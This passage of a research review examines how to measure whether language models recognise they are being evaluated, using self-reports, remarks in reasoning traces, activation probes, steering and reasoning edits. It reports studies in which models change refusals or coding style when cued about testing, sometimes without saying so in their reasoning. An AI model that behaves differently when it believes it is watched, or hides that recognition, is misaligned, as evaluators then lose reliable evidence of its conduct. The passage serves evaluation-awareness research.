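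After responding to each prompt, the model answered two self-report questions, each in five wordings. The first was whether the interaction was an evaluation or real use, and the majority answer was taken as the result. The second was the probability that the interaction was an evaluation, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as "evaluation".

Although the questions were almost the same, kappa ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.16 for GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-5 Mini at 0.59, Qwen3-32B at 0.39 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.36. When GPT-5 Mini answered each question 25 times instead of five, kappa showed no clear trend. For that model, at least, the disagreement arises because its answers about some prompts depend on how the question is worded, not because of random error that further sampling would remove.

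These values limit how strongly self-report can correlate with any other indicator. If we treat kappa as a rough estimate of reliability, Qwen3-32B's self-report could correlate at no more than about 0.62 (the square root of 0.39), even with a perfect measure of awareness. But kappa cannot reach 1 when a model answers "evaluation" at different rates under the two questions. If a model gave that answer to 80% of prompts under one question and 95% under the other, its kappa could not exceed 0.35, so GPT-OSS-120B's low value may partly reflect unequal rates.

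Four of the five models, all except GPT-5 Mini, labelled most real prompts as evaluations, as well as most benchmark prompts. Asking an open question about the user's motive, without mentioning testing, produced fewer "evaluation" labels but was not much more accurate. In early trials, even this question led to about a quarter of prompts being labelled as evaluations because the model took the request to guess a motive as a sign of a test.

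By contrast, a grader found signs of awareness in very few reasoning traces, whether the prompt came from a benchmark or a real user. The rates of awareness in self-reports and reasoning traces were therefore too different for strong item-level agreement to be possible. The comparison does not include kappa between these two indicators, although it had both scores for the same models and prompts.

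Many studies ask a model to judge another model's transcript, whereas item-level agreement concerns whether a model recognizes an evaluation during its own task. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, switching between judging the conversation from outside and from within changed the results about as much as repeating the same test did. That supports using either kind of self-report, at least for single prompts.

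### A probe and written remarks on the same prompts

Heidari and colleagues made the most detailed prompt-by-prompt comparison, but they compared a probe with verbalized awareness rather than two of the three indicators with each other. The two measures roughly agree on average, but much less on individual prompts.

They correlated the probe's score at every layer with the grader's score for verbalized awareness, using each model's 3,000 outputs on prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. Spearman's correlation stayed between -0.19 and 0.19 at every layer of every model. Mutual information, which also detects relationships that do not steadily rise or fall, stayed below 0.04 nats, where zero means independence.

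Unequal rates limit the correlation here too. When a share p of outputs contains a remark and the other measure has no ties, Spearman's correlation cannot exceed about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, with remarks in 5.3% of outputs, the limit is 0.39. For Nemotron 49B, with remarks in 0.17%, it is 0.07, so that model could not have shown a strong correlation.

Converting the correlations to AUROCs removes the effect of the rates. Qwen3-32B had the highest correlation, 0.188, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for separating outputs with a remark from those without. The best random direction in that model's activations reached a correlation of 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67. The probe beat the best random direction in only two of the six models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3 7B.

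Random directions may predict remarks this well because activations reflect many features of a prompt, including its subject and layout. MASK contains six kinds of prompt, and if remarks are more common on some kinds than others, almost any direction that separates the kinds will predict remarks a little. A probe's agreement with the remarks can count as evidence of a shared construct only if it exceeds that of random directions.

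Several features of the study would lower the correlation even if the probe and the remarks had a common cause. All the prompts came from an evaluation, so the correlation could not reflect the probe's ability to separate tests from real use, which is its main strength. The researchers also stopped each output after 1,024 tokens, which would cut off later remarks. They say the main scores come from the response field rather than a separate reasoning trace, but the examples they print from that field are passages of reasoning.

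The grading instructions also affect how many outputs are flagged. The main grader counted only reasoning tied to being evaluated or watched. A looser version, which scored awareness from 0 to 100, flagged 57% to 67% of outputs from the fine-tuned OLMo 3 models, compared with 3% to 6% under the stricter one. Of 80 sampled outputs that only the looser version scored highly, four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most of the others discussed the role or instructions that the prompt had assigned. The looser scores did not correlate with the probe any better, so the strict instructions do not explain the weak agreement.

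These results make it unlikely that this probe and the remarks measure the same thing from prompt to prompt. They don't show whether a model's remarks agree with its answers when someone asks if it is being evaluated, or with changes in its behaviour.

### Separating models, items and their combinations

A single analysis can estimate agreement at both levels. It needs at least two indicators on the same models and items, with several runs of each combination. For indicator A, the probability of a "yes" from model m on item i is

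logit P(A = 1) = μ_A + M_A(m) + I_A(i) + D_A(m, i)

The logit, log(P / (1 − P)), converts a probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit. M is the model's general tendency to score high, I is how much the item raises scores across all models, and D is the remainder specific to that model and item. A second equation with the same terms describes indicator B. Together, the equations form a mixed model with crossed random effects, which gives three correlations between the indicators.

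| Correlation between | What a high value means | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Model effects | Models that score high on A also score high on B | Capability, verbosity, similar training |
| Item effects | Items that provoke A in most models also provoke B | Format, topic, difficulty |
| Model-by-item effects | A model reacts unusually to the same items on both indicators | Memorised benchmarks, unusually long reasoning on some items |

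The model-by-item correlation is the most informative of the three, because constant differences between models and constant differences between items cannot produce it. Suppose a model answers "test" on 60% of items on average, and one item draws that answer 20 percentage points more often than the typical item. Ignoring the logit for simplicity, we add the two and predict 80% for that model on that item. If the model answers "test" in every run, it exceeds the prediction by 20 points. If its remarks about being tested are also more frequent than predicted on that item, and this pattern recurs throughout the data, then whatever made the model suspicious of the item affected both its answers and its reasoning.

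That would be strong evidence of a shared construct, though a narrow one. The two indicators may agree because the model, unlike the others, saw this benchmark in training and recognizes the question. Differences in capability can also still produce agreement. If only strong models notice a faint clue in some items, those models will have high model-by-item effects on those items for both indicators. Adding a term for capability multiplied by the faintness of the clue would test for this.

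The analysis needs repeated runs of each model-item combination, because a single run cannot separate model-by-item effects from chance. The two indicators should also come from separate runs wherever possible, because a model that mentions testing in its reasoning and is then asked whether the prompt is a test, with that reasoning still in context, may say "test" merely to be consistent.

In return, the design makes much better use of a small set of models. Fifteen models provide only 15 points for the correlation between model effects, but with 500 items they provide about 7,000 independent comparisons for the model-by-item correlation. Because the effects are on a logit scale, unequal rates do not limit how high their correlations can be, although the estimates are still imprecise when a remark is very rare.

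The analysis may need a separate term for the wording of the questions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimated the effects of wording on probe scores, using four Qwen 2.5 models, 400 items and 36 combinations of wording for the prompts that define the probe. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item, which means the ranking of the models changed with the wording.

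Noël then calculated how reliable a comparison between models is, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording, reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.54. These figures are based on only four models from one family. Across this family and two others, reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, but in all three the differences between models depended more on the wording than on the items.

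Self-report probably has the same weakness, since *EvalDetectBench* found no question that suited all its main models. A study that asks one question about thousands of items would give a very precise estimate of how each model responds to that question, but a poor estimate of its awareness. With the same number of runs, it would be better to use several wordings on fewer items.

### One latent trait or two

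Another joint analysis compares predictions instead of estimating correlations. Desai and colleagues used it to ask whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. They started with a table of right and wrong answers for each benchmark, with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fitted a standard model from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m − d_i)))

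Here θ_m is a latent trait of the model, such as ability, and d_i is the difficulty of the question. The test for a pair of benchmarks has four steps:

1. Hide 20% of the answers from both tables.
2. Fit one version in which each model has a single trait for both benchmarks, and another in which it has a separate trait for each.
3. Use both versions to predict the hidden answers, and measure the accuracy of the predictions as an AUROC.
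4. Subtract the AUROC of the shared-trait version from that of the separate-trait version, and average the result over ten random choices of hidden answers.

A difference near zero means one trait predicts the answers as well as two. For pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the average was 0.011, about the same as for pairs that supposedly measure the same capability (0.012). For safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, the average was 0.032. The largest difference, 0.062, came from pairing benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests with benchmarks that penalise refusing harmless ones. A model that does well on one kind tends to do badly on the other, which a single trait cannot represent unless the researcher reverses one of the scales.

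To apply the test to evaluation awareness, a researcher would replace the two benchmarks with two indicators measured on the same items, such as whether a model answers "test" and whether it remarks on testing. The item parameters would account for the difference in overall rates, so the indicators would not count as disagreeing just because remarks are rare.

However, the trait belongs to the model, so this version tests whether the indicators rank models alike, even though it uses item-level data. If both indicators followed only general capability, one trait would predict both well. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own analysis and suggest removing the first principal component from each benchmark before comparing them. For evaluation awareness, adding ordinary benchmark questions as a third table would be more direct. If a trait estimated from those questions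 predicted both indicators as well as a trait estimated from the indicators themselves, capability would be enough to explain the agreement.

Exchanging the roles of models and items turns the procedure into a test of item-level agreement. Each item then has a latent degree of test-likeness, and each model has a threshold for each indicator:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_i − c_m)))

One version gives each item a single value of t for both indicators, and the other gives it a separate value for each. The thresholds account for each model's general tendency to say "test" or to remark on testing, including any part of it that comes from capability. If a single value predicts the hidden scores as well as two do, the items that trigger one indicator also trigger the other. Repeating the comparison within one format and one topic would show whether those items share anything besides format and topic.

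Two indicators could still appear to share a trait only because they are scored the same way, for example if a language model grades both. When Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from what they shared, a common score format had twice the weight of a common subject (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks that were graded by a language model and those that were not, sharing language-model grading had a weight of 0.526, and sharing a subject no longer raised the correlation. No published study appears to have used either joint analysis on any two of the three indicators.

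## Experiments that change signs of testing while the model stays the same

When an experimenter compares different prompts within one model, the indicators may move together because the prompts differ in format or topic. Changing one sign of testing at a time, such as a notice in the system prompt or a sentence in the model's reasoning, can reduce this problem. Capability differences between models still cannot explain why the indicators move together.

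### What joint movement can prove

Suppose a researcher adds a notice to 100 requests, telling the model that safety researchers will review its answer. Remarks about testing rise from 5% of reasoning traces to 45%, and refusals rise from 40% to 55%. The model may have recognised a test, mentioned it in its reasoning and become more cautious. Or it may have repeated the notice in its reasoning, as it does with many instructions, while the word "safety" separately made it more likely to refuse. Correlating the two averages can't distinguish these explanations, because with only two conditions, any two measures that both change correlate at 1 or −1.

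It is more informative to check whether refusals rose on the prompts where remarks appeared, which tests for mediation, meaning that the notice affects refusals through the remarks. In the example, the notice adds remarks on 40 prompts and leads to 15 extra refusals. If it raises refusals only through the remarks, all 15 occur on those 40 prompts, so the refusal rate rises by 37.5 points there and stays the same on the other 60. If it raises refusals independently of the remarks, the rate rises by about 15 points in both groups.

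Even a large gap does not prove mediation, because the researcher controls where the notice appears but not where the model makes a remark. On the most harmful requests, the notice might make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, without either causing the other.

### A mediation result that did not replicate

Jonnalagadda (2026) ran this kind of test in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, a single-author draft. It reports 32,170 runs, although the phases it describes add up to 31,370. The notice told models that they were in an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the response, and that someone would compare it with behaviour in deployment. The control was a standard line about being a helpful assistant.

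On harmful requests, Qwen3-235B at first seemed to show mediation, because refusals rose much more on prompts where the notice triggered a remark than on prompts where the model never made one. Jonnalagadda then preregistered a replication on new prompts from the same dataset, and the gap disappeared. The draft reports the last two columns of the table, and the column before them follows by addition.

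| Sample | Prompts (remark triggered / no remark) | Change in refusals, remark triggered | Change in refusals, no remark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63 / 62 | +0.238 | +0.016 | +0.222 |
| Replication | 100 / 92 | +0.200 | +0.217 | −0.017 |

Where the notice led the model to remark on testing, refusals rose by a similar amount in both samples. In the replication, refusals rose just as much on prompts where the model didn't mention testing, which closed the gap. The model's behaviour could therefore change without a remark.

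The replication does not rule out a modest role for remarks. Its 95% interval runs from −0.175 to 0.139, and the original's from 0.014 to 0.429. Averaging the two results, weighted by precision, gives a gap of about +0.07, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.20. This average is probably too high, because the original result was chosen for replication for its large size. The original result also depended on which remarks counted, since under an earlier definition the gap was 0.199 and its interval just included zero.

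The notice had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.7, cutting its refusals from 58.5% to 24.6% on 65 harmful requests where it made no remark in either condition. Opus may have read the clause about deployment as an instruction to behave normally. The absence of remarks is also less certain for Opus than for Qwen, because the researcher saw only summaries of Opus's reasoning and 42.5% of its traces were empty.

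A later phase used prompts from published alignment tests. The table compares changes in refusals on those prompts with rates of remarks on an earlier mix of knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness questions.

| Model | Remarks without notice | Remarks with notice | Change in refusals on alignment tests, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 45.0% | +5.4 (1.4 to 9.4) |
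| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 8.0% | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6% | 6.6% | +5.0 (−1.0 to 12.0) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 2.6% | +3.0 (−5.0 to 11.0) |

Remarks rose in both Qwen and Opus, but refusals rose in one and fell in the other. In a study of many models, such opposite changes would pull the correlation between signed changes in refusals and changes in remarks towards zero, even if recognition of the test caused both changes in every model.

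Jonnalagadda also tested each of the notice's three claims separately. None had a detectable effect on refusals by itself, but in Qwen, the statement that this was an evaluation made remarks about testing 13 times as common in the reasoning trace. The reasoning-trace indicator can therefore respond strongly to a cue that has no detectable effect on refusals.

### Why the label result is only an association

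Another phase of the draft used 200 prompts from Needham and colleagues' dataset, half labelled as evaluations and half as real use. In 2,400 runs, all six models refused evaluation prompts more often than real-use prompts, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points. The difference remained significant for five of the six after correction for multiple tests.

Jonnalagadda could assign the notice at random, but not the label, which describes where a prompt came from. Evaluation prompts differ from ordinary ones in topic, format and how much harm they request. About half of the evaluation prompts came from alignment tests and the rest from tests of ability, which five of the six models almost never refused. Nearly all the extra refusals in those five models must therefore have come from the alignment prompts. The models may have recognised these prompts as tests, or they may have refused them because the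 requests deserved refusal. Jonnalagadda acknowledges that the design cannot separate these explanations. Matched prompts that make the same request with different signs of testing could help separate them.

### Inserting and removing the remarks themselves

Editing the reasoning is a more direct way to learn whether remarks affect behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), testing eight open models, from Qwen3-32B to Kimi K2.5, on four benchmarks of 500 items each. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

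They made three comparisons:

- **Insertion.** They added a sentence about being evaluated to reasoning that had none, then let the model continue. In the control, the added sentence was a reflection unrelated to testing.
- **Removal.** They cut the reasoning just before its first remark about testing and resampled until the model finished without one. In the control, they cut just after the remark.
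- **Natural variation.** They ran each prompt ten times and compared the runs that happened to contain a remark with those that did not.

They measured the change in answers with Cohen's ω. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of answers in a category under the two conditions, then

ω = √( Σ (p₁ − p₀)² / p₀ )

where the sum runs over all the categories. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one.

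With all the models pooled, inserting a remark a third of the way through the reasoning gave an ω of at most 0.06 on any benchmark. Removing remarks gave at most 0.12. Natural variation gave at most 0.31, with no answer category changing by more than 3.7 percentage points. A change that small can give an ω of 0.31 when the answer is rare. With two categories, a rise from 1.4% to 5.1% would be enough, and would make the answer more than three times as common.

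On the political benchmark, a remark about the test at the very start of the reasoning moved 11.3% of answers towards taking no side (ω = 0.27), but the same kind of remark a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, in which case the remark may not influence the answer.

Pooling also hid differences between models. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests, while every other model had an ω below 0.08. On political questions, inserted remarks moved GPT-OSS-120B's answers 26.1 points to the left, while the other models that changed became less willing to take a side.

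Knecht and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The models rarely behaved badly on the safety and alignment benchmarks, so an inserted remark could do little to improve their behavior. The inserted remarks were few and generic, and language models did the grading. Removal was often incomplete because models kept returning to the idea of a test, frequently through all 20 attempts. The results cover only open models and only awareness that appears in the text.

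The lack of room for improvement may explain a conflicting result. Aranguri, of Goodfire, cites an experiment in which such remarks increased Kimi K2.5's refusals on the adversarial Fortress benchmark. Knecht and colleagues found almost no effect on safety. Because both results come from the same model, the difference probably lies in the prompts or the method.

Generic sentences about testing could also hide opposing effects that cancel out. Zhuang and Aranguri inserted more specific sentences into Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 52 Fortress prompts, sampling 50 continuations for each. Some described the user as testing the model's abilities, and others as testing its limits. Compared with the generic "The user is testing me", 10 of the 11 sentences changed compliance in the direction the researchers predicted. The largest reported contrast between the two kinds was 21.9 percentage points. However,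 the paper is inconsistent about the direction, since sentences about ability lowered compliance according to its results section but lowered refusals according to its discussion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the content of a remark about testing can affect this model's compliance, but not evidence of which content makes the model more cautious.

The reasoning-trace and behavioural indicators could still measure the same thing even though remarks in the trace have only weak effects on behaviour. The edited traces show only that most of any agreement between the indicators must come from something that precedes the remark, which could be recognition of a test or a feature of the prompt.

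### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also change the activations that may produce both a model's remarks about being tested and its behaviour. An Anthropic system card excerpt in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that suppressing a direction separating testing from conversation reduced these remarks and moderately increased misbehaviour. Random directions had much smaller effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, after its developer suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content. Heidari and colleagues raised the rate of remarks by steering four of their six models, but did not measure refusals or other safety behaviour.

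As with other steering results, one direction may affect remarks about being tested and misbehaviour separately. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, a study of QwQ-32B, suppressing the 1,000 neurons most associated with these remarks greatly reduced them on a benchmark of harmful tasks but barely changed refusals. Suppressing more neurons kept lowering refusals after the remarks had almost disappeared. If refusals depended mainly on the remarks, most of the drop in refusals should have come with the first 1,000 neurons.

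The researchers also examined questions on which the model made no remark either before or after the intervention. Suppressing 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while suppressing the same number of random neurons reduced them to 54.5%. The drop could reflect the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, weaker unstated awareness, or some other internal change.

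### A trained sign of recognition

Refusals are a poor test of unstated awareness because many other things affect them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a short experiment on a behaviour more clearly linked to testing. It used a model that Hua and colleagues had trained on documents claiming that evaluators prefer Python code with type hints, which label the kind of data a program expects, while ordinary users prefer simpler code. The institute told the model that it was either being evaluated or in real use, then compared its type hints with its remarks.

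With reasoning on, the model used type hints about 70% of the time in the evaluation condition and 12% of the time in the other condition. Nearly all the extra type hints came with a remark about evaluation in the reasoning trace, so the behaviour and the trace agreed closely here.

That agreement disappeared when the researcher interfered with the reasoning. When told to answer immediately, the model made almost no remarks but used type hints about 25% of the time under evaluation and 11% in real use. In another test, the researcher took responses that contained a remark and resampled them up to 20 times until the remark disappeared. Type hints still appeared about half the time, far above the baseline of roughly 10%.

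UK AISI distinguishes three ways a sign of testing can affect behaviour. The model can state that it is being evaluated and act on that. The sign can influence the model's written reasoning without the model mentioning the test, for example by leading it to dwell on "professional" code. Or the sign can affect behaviour without going through the written reasoning. The rate was higher after resampling than with no reasoning, which suggests that the sign does influence reasoning without being mentioned, although the resampled responses were a selected group.

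The experiment was small and artificial. The prompts explicitly stated whether the model was being evaluated, and similar wordings produced much weaker effects. The training documents may also have made the model more likely to mention evaluation. The close agreement found when reasoning was turned on is therefore weak evidence about ordinary models. However, the type hints that remained after resampling show that removing remarks about evaluation does not necessarily remove what caused them.

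### Different properties or unstated awareness?

When behaviour and reasoning traces agree only weakly, they may be measuring different things. For instance, the model may respond to a notice's wording without recognising a test, while its remarks depend on habits from training. Alternatively, both may depend on recognising the test, but the trace misses many cases because the model does not write that recognition down. These explanations lead to different predictions.

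| Observation | If the indicators measure different things | If the trace misses unstated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs per prompt instead of one | Agreement stays low | Agreement rises, if the model sometimes mentions what it recognises |
| Asking the model afterwards about runs without remarks | "Test" answers do not predict changes in behaviour | "Test" answers are more common where behaviour changed |
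| Several unrelated signs of testing | Each affects behaviour according to its own wording or topic | All change behaviour in a similar way within one model |
| Matched cues that do not suggest a test | They change behaviour as much as signs of testing do | They have less effect |

The best evidence that ordinary models leave awareness unstated comes from Aranguri, whose method calculates the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary. For Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, whether a run contained a remark about testing explained only 0.4% of the variance in this score, while whether the prompt produced a remark in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. On prompts that did, the score was therefore about as high in runs without a remark as in runs with one, and chance largely determined which runs contained one.

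The score also separated Fortress prompts from real conversations better than remarks did, with an AUROC of 0.79 from one run, compared with 0.75 for the rate of remarks over 100 runs. But the score measures only how ready the model is to write a sentence, which does not show that the model has a belief about testing or acts on it. A habit of writing that sentence after harmful requests could produce the same score.

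This finding changes how to read the natural comparison by Knecht and colleagues, who found that runs with and without a remark usually gave similar answers to the same prompt. We would expect this result if recognition has no effect on behaviour, but equally if it has a large effect and the silent runs also recognise the test. Separating these explanations requires changing the signs of testing in the prompt, because when the prompt stays the same, both groups of runs may be aware of the test.

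Jonnalagadda's replication changed the prompt, and behaviour shifted without remarks about being tested. The shift could reflect unstated awareness or a direct response to the notice's wording. The neuron-level results from QwQ-32B offer some support for separate causes.

The trained marker in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows that a model can signal that it recognises a test without saying so in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, announcing an evaluation in the system prompt raised the marker's rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. Because the researchers trained the model not to mention this recognition, the result proves that unstated recognition is possible, not that it is common. They also tried to predict the marker from activations with three families of methods. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks,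 and none was clearly better than chance on all four, so internal measurements cannot yet settle whether a model has recognised a test that it doesn't mention.

Unstated awareness is a risky explanation without an independent measure, because it can account for any disagreement after the fact. Self-reports could provide that measure, but none of the prompt or reasoning experiments described here combined them with behaviour and reasoning traces. A researcher could vary the signs of testing, record the model's behaviour and remarks in one set of runs, and ask it in another whether the same prompts were tests. If "test" answers predicted changes in behaviour even when the reasoning didn't mention testing, and matched cues unrelated to testing had no such effect, the model was probably aware of testing without stating it in the trace. If the answers predicted neither behaviour nor remarks, it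 would be much harder to argue that the measures reflect a shared construct.
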